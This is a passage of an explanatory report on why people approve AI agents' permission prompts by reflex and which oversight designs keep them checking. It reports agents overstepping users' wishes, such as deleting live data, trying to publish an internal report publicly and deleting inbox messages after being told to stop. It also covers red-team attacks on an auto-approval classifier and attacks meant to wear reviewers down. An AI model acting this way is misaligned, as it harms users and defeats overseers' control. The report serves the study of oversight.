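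Anthropic does not report how experienced the testers were or how often they rejected harmless requests. Without the second figure, readers cannot tell whether the testers missed the danger or had doubts and approved anyway. The company also published the results in an announcement promoting auto mode. Still, even if real stakes had tripled the testers' catch rate, it would have been about 41%, less than half that of auto mode.

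### How much of the failure is decline?

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is the pattern people mean by "approval fatigue".

But the decline accounts for only about 4% of the testers' misses, because they missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early on. They missed 910 in total. If they had kept up their early catch rate throughout, they would have stopped about 179 commands, 36 more than they did. After 50 prompts, they missed 95 of every 100 dangerous commands, but at their early rate they would still have missed 83.

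Anthropic does not define "early", so testers may have been more careful on the first prompt. Habituation could have started within a few prompts, since the brain's visual response to a warning drops the second time it appears. Exhaustion is a less likely explanation, because 5 to 15 minutes of demanding work has almost no measurable effect on the next task. Some testers may have arrived tired from other work, but answering prompts would not have caused that tiredness.

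Tiredness may not explain the whole decline either. If testers' alertness follows a bell curve, and they catch a dangerous command only when their alertness is above a certain level, a fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5% means average alertness dropped by about 0.69 standard deviations. That figure can be compared with effect sizes (d) in research on ego depletion.

| Source of the drop | d | Catch rate, starting from 17% |
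|---|---|---|
| Short effort, average of two large tests | 0.07 | 15% |
| 30 to 40 minutes of intense effort | about 0.33 | 10% |
| Observed after 50 or more prompts | 0.69 | 5% |

The comparison is rough, because answering prompts is very different from the laboratory tasks. Anthropic also does not report whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random, so the testers who saw it late may have been the ones who clicked through prompts fastest. But if the laboratory results apply even roughly, something besides tiredness contributed. Testers may have become habituated, or reasonably concluded after 50 harmless prompts that the next one would be harmless too.

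The early misses matter for anyone who hopes to improve oversight by keeping reviewers fresh. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a certain number of requests, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request until reliability reaches 20%. When the reviewer could handle 25 requests before tiring, sending every action for review let through 57% of the dangerous ones, while sending only the riskiest 64% of actions let through 42%.

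Turan acknowledges that real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh and calls for a study with people. Anthropic's data suggest that these mistakes greatly reduce the benefit of keeping reviewers fresh. In Turan's simulation, keeping the reviewer fresh can raise the catch rate from 20% to 100%, but keeping Anthropic's testers fresh would have raised theirs only from 5% to 17%.

### What experienced users do

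Anthropic's February study also found that more experienced users of Claude Code relied more on fully automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used it in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with about 750 sessions. Decision fatigue cannot explain a change this gradual, because the capacity it depletes recovers overnight. Growing trust can explain it, though people who dislike prompts may also be more likely to keep using an agent that lets them turn prompts off.

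Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the user's message and the moment the agent stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have shifted from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, but the figures are weak evidence that experienced users are more watchful. Someone who approves each action can stop the agent by rejecting a prompt, so interruptions should become more common once the prompts are gone. Users also interrupted for mostly mundane reasons, most often to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). None of the five reasons Anthropic lists involved an agent about to do something dangerous. The Decoder's *AI agents are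 thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes from the same study that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) independently surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asking how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Sixty-four percent often did so for at least one type. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for connecting to the internet or outside tools.

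Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code were not reliably more careful about its actions. Among them, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. A general loss of mental capacity should affect both kinds of checking. Supporters of the limited-resource view could reply that developers save their energy for the code because it matters more to them, but that explanation is hard to distinguish from the effort-cost view.

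Developers who knew about the risks did not report checking more closely either. Of those who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported more approvals without close review than others did, for six of the seven types of action.

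The survey relies on self-reports, and the researchers discarded 380 of 583 responses as incomplete, duplicated, rushed or otherwise unreliable, so the exact percentages may not hold for developers in general. Half of the respondents both said that agents reduced their workload and rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely mentally demanding. Overseeing agents may therefore tire people, even if tiredness is not the main reason they approve requests without checking them.

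Before its experiment on hidden defects, *Looks Fine to Me* interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who said how closely they checked depended on the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the system. One called failing to check "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness, and associated it with tiredness and slouching. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, similarly concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep work moving.

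### What each view predicts

The three views make different predictions about permission prompts, and each leads to a different remedy.

| | Limited-resource view | Effort-cost view | Attention view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses early in a session | Few, unless users arrive depleted | Many, if checking seems to cost more than it is worth | Many, because dangerous requests are rare and prompts look alike |
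| Decline later on | Yes, for as long as users weigh each request | Yes, as checking becomes tedious and the agent seems safe | Yes, through habituation and lapses |
| Plans compared with prompts | Equal care, unless users save their effort for plans | More care with plans, because mistakes in them are costly and easier to spot | More care with plans, because they vary and often need changes |
| Effect of rest | Restores careful checking | Helps if it makes checking less unpleasant | Reverses some of the decline but not the early misses |
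| Effect of a reward for catching danger | Helps for a while, but later tasks suffer | Helps without harming later tasks | Makes people readier to object, but not much better at noticing |
| Remedy | Fewer decisions and more breaks | Easier checks and consequences for missing problems | Fewer, more varied prompts, with real problems among them |
| Result that would support it | An hour of hard decisions on other work lowers the catch rate from the first prompt | A reward raises the catch rate even in tired users, and later work does not suffer | Recent exposure to dangerous requests raises the catch rate more than rest or a reward does |

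The early misses are the strongest evidence against the limited-resource view as the main explanation. The later decline fits all three views. The high rejection rate for plans fits the effort-cost and attention views about equally well, because plans differ from prompts in almost every respect that matters under either view. None of these studies varied rest or rewards, which would help distinguish the views.

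Another, simpler possibility is that many users don't understand what they are approving. A short command can start a long script, and even an alert, well-paid reviewer who sees only the command may not know what the script does. Anthropic describes its planted commands as clearly dangerous, but the danger may have been clear only to the people who chose them. Users who don't understand the commands would need better explanations or training, and rest and rewards would do little to help them.

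An experiment about the size of Anthropic's could test these explanations together. Researchers could randomly place the dangerous command at the 5th or 60th prompt. They could also randomly assign testers to rest or make difficult decisions for an hour beforehand, to receive a flat fee or a bonus for stopping dangerous commands, and to see a raw command or a plain description of its effects. Some testers would see other dangerous commands earlier in the session. With 1,050 testers, each comparison would have about 525 people per group, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 17% to 24%.

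### Fatigue as the assumed cause in policy

Policy documents tend to treat the cause of reflexive approval as settled. The framework that Reid and colleagues wrote for the Australian government blames decision fatigue and recommends a maximum review load for each person. A limit makes sense if reviewers wear out, but it will achieve less if they miss most problems from the start. The framework also recommends that organisations compare what reviewers catch under normal conditions with what they catch when given plenty of time, which could show how much load matters.

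In 2026, Perplexity and Anthropic also told the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that approval fatigue was a core weakness of confirmation prompts. In March, Anthropic blamed approval fatigue that builds up over time, but by August it was calling manual review "habitual". That description fits its data better because a habit doesn't require tiredness.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This covers systems that screen job applicants, for example, but not most coding agents. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to override the output, decide not to use the system, and intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

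The article calls for effective oversight, though it doesn't mention fatigue, require a person to approve every action or set a minimum catch rate. A review step that lets through 86% of clearly dangerous actions would be hard to defend as effective, whether the reviewers were tired, unmotivated or inattentive.

The requirement about automation bias relies on awareness, which seems to offer little protection on its own. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in 2010 that instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who knew about problems with agents reported more unchecked approvals. An organisation could satisfy the article's wording by warning its reviewers about automation bias and giving them a stop button, but those reviewers could still miss most problems.

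### Does the cause matter if software checks better?

Supporters of automatic review can reply that the cause doesn't matter. If people approve almost everything by reflex, their approval protects nobody, and software that catches far more should take over.

This argument is convincing for routine actions with obvious dangers. No remedy supported by evidence seems likely to close the gap between catching 13.6% of dangerous commands and catching 89%. Perfect rest would have brought Anthropic's testers back to about 17%. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, payment and feedback together doubled the rate at which people rejected a chatbot's wrong answers, and a similar improvement here would raise that 17% to about 34%. Automatic review also rarely gets in the way of harmless actions. In Anthropic's tests on 10,000 real actions by its own employees' agents, an early version of auto mode blocked only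 0.4% of harmless ones, and the agent could usually find another way to proceed. Simon Willison, a software developer who comments on AI tools, agrees that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but notes that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and used a model to rate the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting data from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

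These percentages don't show how common such harm is across all sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1 in 1,000 manual sessions but 3 in 1,000 auto mode sessions, the overall rates would be 6.3 and 7.2 per 100,000, and auto mode would look slightly worse. People may also choose a different mode for risky work.

Automatic review does worse when the danger depends on what the user wanted. Anthropic tested the early version on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user intended, and the early version missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the risk but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a set of changes has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

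Anthropic acknowledged in March that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review every action. In August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. But if people miss 86% of clearly dangerous commands, they may well not do much better with high-stakes changes.

If software handles the routine requests, all three views give some reason to expect that people will review the rest carefully. Reviewers would make fewer decisions, each decision would matter more, and a larger share of the requests they saw would be dangerous. The views differ on what could still go wrong. On the limited-resource view, difficult decisions elsewhere might wear reviewers out. On the effort-cost view, reviewers might not care enough because the damage would fall on other people. On the attention view, they might stop noticing problems because even high-stakes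 requests are nearly always safe. Which view is correct therefore matters most for the decisions that automatic review leaves to people.

The case for automatic review doesn't extend to plans, because users don't approve them by reflex. Rejecting a plan also gives the agent information that a safety check can't provide. A classifier that looks for harm could correctly approve every step of a task the user never meant to start. The developers in Wu and colleagues' survey most often intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% had intervened because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than the user wanted.

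Personal choices are even further from what Anthropic tested. Software can check that a hotel is within budget, but not whether a couple would enjoy spending their anniversary there. Some users will want to make such choices themselves even if an assistant would choose well, like the people in Owens and colleagues' betting experiment who gave up earnings to stay in control. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps for individual and small-team subscribers, although the test results it had published covered only Claude Code.

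Researchers are starting to study approval outside programming. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares three arrangements for people without a software background: approving each action, leaving the review to software, and writing reusable rules in plain language about actions such as spending money, sending messages and deleting files. With rules, users decide once which choices to keep for themselves, so an assistant could buy printer paper without asking but would check before booking a holiday. However, a rule may not suit a situation the user didn't foresee. Someone who requires approval for any purchase over $50 could miss the last seat on a $60 train home while the assistant waits for a reply.

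## Which oversight designs keep people checking

An organisation that wants people to catch an agent's mistakes can change which requests reach them, what the requests look like, how people must respond and how long they work. Researchers have tested most of these changes, but usually on people searching images or taking advice, and rarely on people answering an agent's requests.

### Filtering out routine requests

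The most popular proposal is to let software handle routine requests and send only the rest to people. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common version in which some rules block actions that are never acceptable, others let low-risk actions through, and a person decides whatever is left. The rules sort actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has also argued that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to people.

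Filtering should help because people miss more problems when problems are rare. We can estimate the size of this effect with the ideal observer model from signal detection theory. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests, one of them harmful, and the reviewer has a sensitivity of 2 and treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. With 199 harmless requests for each harmful one, the reviewer should object only when the evidence exceeds 1 + ln(199)/2, or about 3.65. Evidence from harmful requests averages 2, so the reviewer has only about a 5% chance of catching the harmful one.

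Now add a filter that passes on 10 of the 200 requests and includes the harmful one 90% of the time. Each request that reaches the reviewer has a 9% chance of being harmful, so there are about 10.1 harmless requests for each harmful one. The criterion falls to 1 + ln(10.1)/2, or about 2.16, and the reviewer catches 43.8% of the harmful requests that arrive. The overall catch rate is:

0.90 × 0.438 ≈ 39%

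This calculation assumes that the reviewer knows how common harmful requests are and adjusts accordingly. It also assumes that harmful requests are as easy to recognise after filtering as before. That is doubtful, because a filter removes the requests that look safest and leaves harmless ones that resemble harmful requests. The table shows how much the result depends on such assumptions.

| Assumption | Catch rate without the filter | Catch rate with the filter |
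|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 5% | 39% |
| A miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm | 31% | 76% |
| Filtered requests are harder to judge (sensitivity 1.5) | 5% | 19% |
| Filtered requests are much harder to judge (sensitivity 1) | 5% | 3% |

Filtering also creates a new risk, because nobody sees what the filter drops. In the example, even a perfect reviewer could not catch more than 90% of harmful requests. Spot checks of the dropped requests would rarely reveal the problem, since only about 1 in 1,900 would be harmful. Sending planted attacks through the filter is more efficient. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, did this for Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic used some of the attacks to strengthen the classifier, whose miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed the attacks to expose weaknesses, so these figures do not show how often auto mode fails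 in ordinary use.

If the software in the example blocked all ten suspicious requests, it would stop 90% of the harmful ones instead of 39%, but it would also block about nine harmless requests each time. A reviewer can let those harmless actions through, but with a reviewer, more than half of the harmful ones also go ahead. That tradeoff may be worthwhile if blocking a harmless action causes significant problems, but often the agent can find another way to do the job. Auto mode blocks suspicious actions itself and returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

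Ting Yan tested filtering in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, where 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant during a day of email, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, 11 served the day's goals and 7 went beyond them, such as buying $12 travel insurance or reading the user's bank transactions. One group reviewed every action. For another, a language model let 8 actions run without review and sent participants the other 10, including all 7 that went too far.

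The filter raised the share of requests that deserved a refusal from 39% to 70% and saved each person about 22 seconds, but people who used it blocked only 54% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% in the group asked to approve every action. This counts against the idea that people will review carefully once software removes the routine requests. But excessive actions were common in both groups, so the experiment did not test filtering where it should help most, when only one request in hundreds is harmful. Some participants may also have welcomed the extra actions, since more than 80% in both groups let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight.

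### Reviewing plans and batches

Asking about a whole plan before the work starts, or about a batch of changes afterwards, also reduces the number of requests, and it gives the reviewer context. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. For example, copying a customer list into a folder looks harmless unless the reviewer can see that the next step makes the folder public.

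Grouping actions also makes problems less rare among the items a person checks. If one of an agent's 200 actions is harmful, presenting them in ten batches of 20 raises the share of items with a problem from one in 200 to one in ten, and the ideal observer's catch rate rises from 5% to 46%. However, this assumes that the harmful action stands out as clearly among 19 harmless ones as it does alone.

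Fewer, better-timed requests would also interrupt people less. *Precision Proactivity* (Lepine, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 34 finance professionals who valued a company with help from GPT-4o. The strongest predictor of worse work was the model switching to a different part of the task. The study estimated mental load from transcripts and is correlational, so the professionals' difficulties may have caused some of the disorder in the conversations. Still, it gives some reason to hold an agent's questions until a natural break in the work.

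Users seem to read plans, since they reject 39% of those Claude Code shows them, but a good plan doesn't guarantee good actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites research on "approval laundering", in which the action that runs differs from the one the user approved. Reviewing a batch of actions afterwards avoids this problem because the user sees what the agent did, but it comes too late if the agent has sent an email or deleted the only copy of a file.

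*Let the Agent Do It?* found that software practitioners already combine setting limits in advance, following the work and reviewing the result. It recommends that tools let users rule out a whole approach as well as refuse a single action. In an incident at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode stopped it, but a user who refused only that attempt would not have told the agent to keep the report inside the company.

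### Planted test items

Airports use threat image projection as a more direct remedy for rare targets. As *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains, the system adds pre-recorded images of guns, knives or bombs to X-rays of real luggage, so screeners see threats more often and get feedback they would otherwise almost never receive. Airports mainly use it to train and monitor staff. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take more training.

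Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that planted items can also improve detection directly. While observers did a long search for rare guns and knives, the researchers inserted a short burst of images, half of which contained a weapon, and told them after each image whether they were right. After the burst, observers found more of the rare weapons.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) repeated this with 102 students who looked for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. Some students received 50 extra displays in a burst, while others received them scattered among the ordinary ones. Both arrangements improved detection on the ordinary displays without a noticeable rise in false alarms. In a later experiment with 32 students, scattering one extra display for every three ordinary ones raised the detection rate from 68.0% to 75.6%,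 which removed about a quarter of the misses.

The improvement was narrow, however. In another experiment, 160 students looked for either a T or an O. When every planted target was a T, they got better at finding Ts but not Os. An organisation that plants only dangerous deletions may therefore not improve its reviewers' ability to spot data leaks.

Researchers also disagree about why planted items work. Caruso and colleagues say Wolfe's bursts lower the amount of evidence people require. But Becker and colleagues tracked students' eye movements and found that the students looked sooner at shapes resembling the planted target and did not accept weaker evidence. If planted items mainly teach people where to look, they may help less with a one-line permission prompt.

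Planting bad requests could help a lot if it makes reviewers flag requests on weaker evidence. Adding ten to the 200 in the earlier example would raise the ideal observer's chance of catching the real bad request from 5% to about 33%, with one or two false alarms. This works only if reviewers can't tell the planted requests from real bad ones and try equally hard to catch both.

Giving feedback on every item makes the prevalence effect larger, probably by repeatedly confirming that there is nothing to find. In Becker and colleagues' last experiment, planted items seemed to help even without feedback, by making targets appear more common. An organisation should therefore be able to tell reviewers which requests were planted without also telling them each time they correctly approved a harmless one.

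Planted items may not be the best use of extra effort. In a breast-screening task, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that they did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen. Double screening roughly doubles the labour, and Becker and colleagues note that studies disagree about whether it solves the problem of rare targets. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that having two people each look for a different kind of target reduces misses. When checking an AI agent's work, one reviewer could look for data leaks and the other for destructive commands.

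Anthropic planted only one dangerous command per tester, to measure how often testers caught them. No one has tested whether planting them repeatedly would improve the catch rate.

### Warnings that change appearance

Vance and colleagues found that warnings that vary in appearance hold phone users' attention better than identical ones. Varied warnings are easy to build, but their effect on people who approve an agent's actions is unknown.

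*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites Böhme and Köpsell's finding that people tend to accept consent dialogs that resemble familiar boilerplate. An unfamiliar design may therefore make users read a request, but they also have to understand it, and they can't learn what a hidden script does from a red border. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends showing an action's consequences and whether the user can undo it. Clear wording may be necessary, but it does not seem to be enough. In Yan's experiment, every request described the action in plain language, including any recipient or amount of money, but people who reviewed all 18 requests still approved 40% of the excessive actions.

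### Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's

People who see an AI's answer first may use it as a starting point and adjust too little. Asking them to record their own answer beforehand forces them to think about the problem. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), where 199 people tried to cut the carbohydrates in meals. They compared three designs: deciding before seeing the AI's suggestion, waiting for it, and having to ask for it. Taken together, these designs made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions than when they saw a suggestion and an explanation from the start. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, and those who enjoy thinking benefited more.

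Recording an answer before seeing the AI's does not make people stick to it. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had 455 people make personal finance decisions, always choosing an option before the AI responded. Participants who did not rate their financial skill highly and always received advice switched to the AI's choice in 73% of final-phase decisions. The advice was always sound, so switching did no harm, but many would probably switch just as readily if it were wrong.

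This remedy suits advice better than permission prompts. When an agent asks permission to run a command, the user usually has no view of which command it should run, and forming one would take much of the time the agent was meant to save. It would be easier to ask the user once, before the agent presents its plan, which files or accounts the task should affect. The user could then compare the plan with that list.

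Simply slowing people down is less promising. Becker and colleagues review attempts to make people search more thoroughly for rare targets. Neither pointing out the parts of a display they hadn't looked at nor showing half the items at a time helped. Forcing people to wait before responding did not eliminate the problem, although Caruso and colleagues cite an experiment in which it helped somewhat.

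### Breaks and rotation

Breaks restored performance on Mackworth's clock test, but the English mammography specialists found cancers at the same rate without breaks. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers' catch rate fell from 17% early on to 5% later, and rest could probably have raised it only back to 17%.

Rotation may do more, because it changes the task as well as providing relief. In a later flight simulation, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had some participants take over the engine monitoring from the automation for ten minutes. When the automation resumed, these participants detected more of its failures than those who had never had manual control. A developer could do one task in ten without the agent, but nobody has reported whether this improves the review of the other nine.

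Both measures take working time, and rotating reviewers requires a second qualified person, which someone using an agent at home doesn't have. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving a reviewer a break after they miss a planted error. This is sensible if reviewers normally catch most planted errors, but not if they perform like Anthropic's testers. A tester who catches 17% of dangerous commands has a 16% chance of missing ten in a row, and one who catches 5% has a 60% chance. Results on ten test items therefore wouldn't reliably show whether a reviewer was fresh or tired.

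### AI that withholds advice

An AI system can also reduce the burden on its users by withholding advice when it has nothing reliable to add. To test how people respond to this, Wolczynski and colleagues gave one group advice on all eight financial decisions, while another group got the message "No advice available" on two of the first six. Everyone received advice on the last two, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's choice.

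| Participants | Always received advice | Sometimes received none |
|---|---|---|
| Rated their financial skill highly | 38% switched | 53% switched |
| Everyone else | 73% switched | 68% switched |

Self-rated experts became more receptive to advice when the AI was sometimes silent, and they also found the task less demanding. Everyone else became less receptive, but not by a statistically significant amount. Wolczynski and colleagues think the lower demand made the experts more receptive, but in their own analysis it accounts for only about 2 percentage points of the 15-point difference. They also measured how demanding the task felt at the end, so people who had found the advice useful may have remembered the task as easier.

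The AI in the experiment made no mistakes, so the experiment does not show that withholding advice helps people catch them. The AI withheld advice at random, although it told participants that it gave advice when this was likely to help. If an AI's advice were sometimes wrong, experts who were more receptive to it could accept more errors. Withholding advice may be safest when a decision is doubtful, because the user might accept a recommendation too readily.

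### Mitchell and colleagues' inventory

Mitchell and colleagues sort more than twenty measures into six groups. They took most of the measures from research on other kinds of automation and tested none on agents. The table separates measures that researchers have tested in some setting from those for which Mitchell and colleagues give a rationale but no measured effect on how many errors people catch.

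| Group | Tested in some setting | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Making users think first | Recording one's own answer; choosing whether to see the AI's | Questions such as "what evidence would change your mind?"; explicit checks before consequential steps |
| Choosing what needs approval | Automatic checks; limits on what an agent may do alone | Reviewing related actions together; interfaces that direct attention to likely problems |
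| Monitoring reviewers and agents | Planted errors | Tracking review times, rejections and requests for evidence; watching whether the agent's style changes as users tire; auditing past decisions; using other AI systems as monitors |
| Training | Warnings about automation bias, which do not prevent it | Regular work without AI; practice in evaluating AI output; learning to notice lapses in one's own attention |
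| Workload | Breaks; temporary return to manual work | Sharing long or high-stakes tasks among several people |
| Roles | Rewards for accuracy | Reviewers with relevant expertise; reviewers who do not benefit from approval; no targets that reward speed |

Two of the proposals are Mitchell and colleagues' own. One is to track whether reviewers still ask for more information when the stakes rise. The other is to watch for changes in the agent's style, which could reveal that it has learned to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries for tired users.

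Some of the monitoring measures are hard to interpret. Mitchell and colleagues treat falling review times with unchanged approval rates as a sign of fading attention, but the English mammography specialists also worked faster as they went on, without missing more cancers. Fewer rejections could also mean that the agent has improved. Planted errors are more informative because the organisation knows which requests the reviewer should have refused.

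Having someone other than the user approve an agent's actions is among the most promising untested ideas, because it addresses a problem that rest and better prompts don't. The person who approves an action usually wants the task finished and may bear little of the loss if something goes wrong. A reviewer who gains nothing from a quick approval has less reason to skim. But such a reviewer also knows less about what the user wanted, so this design suits security and safety checks better than checks of whether the agent understood the task.

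### Annoyance, lost trust and fading gains

People may soon turn off safeguards that annoy them. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt. That share was growing by about one percentage point a week, and most of these users had rules broad enough to permit almost anything. Gusto, a payroll company, told Anthropic that it adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass permission checks completely.

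An employer can lock the settings, but people can still click without reading. It makes more sense to add friction only to the few actions that could do serious, permanent damage. Designers should not rely on user ratings to judge which safeguards work. Participants in Yan's experiment felt about equally in control under all three arrangements, even though one blocked about 20 percentage points fewer excessive actions than requiring approval for every action did.

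Planted errors could also damage trust if reviewers resent being tested in secret or assume that a real attack is just another test. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results to judge employees. They also note that people may learn to score well without doing the job better. Airport screening shows that planted threats can become a normal part of a job, but it doesn't show whether screeners resent them. An organisation could reduce these risks by telling reviewers that it plants errors, revealing each one immediately, and keeping the results out of pay decisions.

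It is also uncertain whether the gains last. Wolfe's bursts kept helping after targets became rare again, but that experiment, like those by Becker and colleagues, tested people only briefly. Automatic filters don't tire, and auto mode's catch rate did not fall during long sessions. But attackers can adapt to both people and filters. According to the Singapore Consensus, researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks that wear reviewers down with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries. Designs will therefore need retesting as new attacks appear.

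### Designs for everyday personal decisions

Experts can usually agree on which commands are dangerous in a security review, but the right choice of hotel, gift or reply to a friend depends on what the user wants. A person who approves an unnecessary but welcome lounge pass has not made a mistake, even if it wasn't part of the original task.

Standing instructions let users state their wishes once. In Yan's experiment, 35 people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. This reduced the average number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9. But setting the rules took time, so the total time saved was only about 13 seconds and could have been due to chance.

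The rules also gave less protection than approving each action. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions instead of settling them. When the assistant asked, they approved 67% of the excessive actions, compared with 40% among people who reviewed every action. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, users had approved 133 themselves. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan also added participants to this group after the initial random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

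Yan judged actions by the assigned task, not by what people wanted, so these approvals may not have been errors. But before the task, participants had said how they wanted the assistant to handle such actions. Outcomes matched these wishes only about 75% of the time in the other two groups, and no more often for people with standing rules. Some may have changed their minds for good reasons when they saw the details, while others may have just gone along with the assistant.

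An instruction protects a user only if software enforces it. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it deleted messages from a real inbox, even after being told to stop. Enforcement can also fail. Yan built a program that uses a language model to work out which rules apply to each tool an agent might use. For "never" rules, the program failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Asking the user about uncertain cases reduced failures to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%.

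Spending limits are simpler because a bank or payment service can enforce them without interpreting anything. They also cap losses when the user isn't watching. A limit on each purchase is not enough, because an assistant with a $50 limit could make ten purchases of $49. A monthly limit of $100 caps the loss at $100 a month, but it will sometimes stop a purchase the user wants.

Making actions reversible gives users a second chance to decide. An assistant can save an email as a draft, move files to a recycle bin or book a room with free cancellation. The students in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment missed far fewer rare targets when they could correct their last answer. Reversibility can cost money, though. If a room costs $200 without refunds and $230 with free cancellation, the higher rate saves money on average only if the chance of cancelling is above about 13%.

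Periodic review can replace many small approvals with one longer review of the assistant's decisions. No experiment has tested this for personal decisions, but the gap between stated wishes and outcomes in Yan's study suggests how to do it. Once a month, a user could write down a few preferences before opening the assistant's record, then compare them with five randomly chosen decisions from it. This would make it harder to accept a choice just because the assistant has already made it.

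The review could also improve the standing rules. An assistant might propose changing "ask" to "allow" for restaurant bookings because its user approved the last twenty, but those approvals may reflect fatigue rather than preference. Before agreeing, the user should consider how many of those dinners were worth having.
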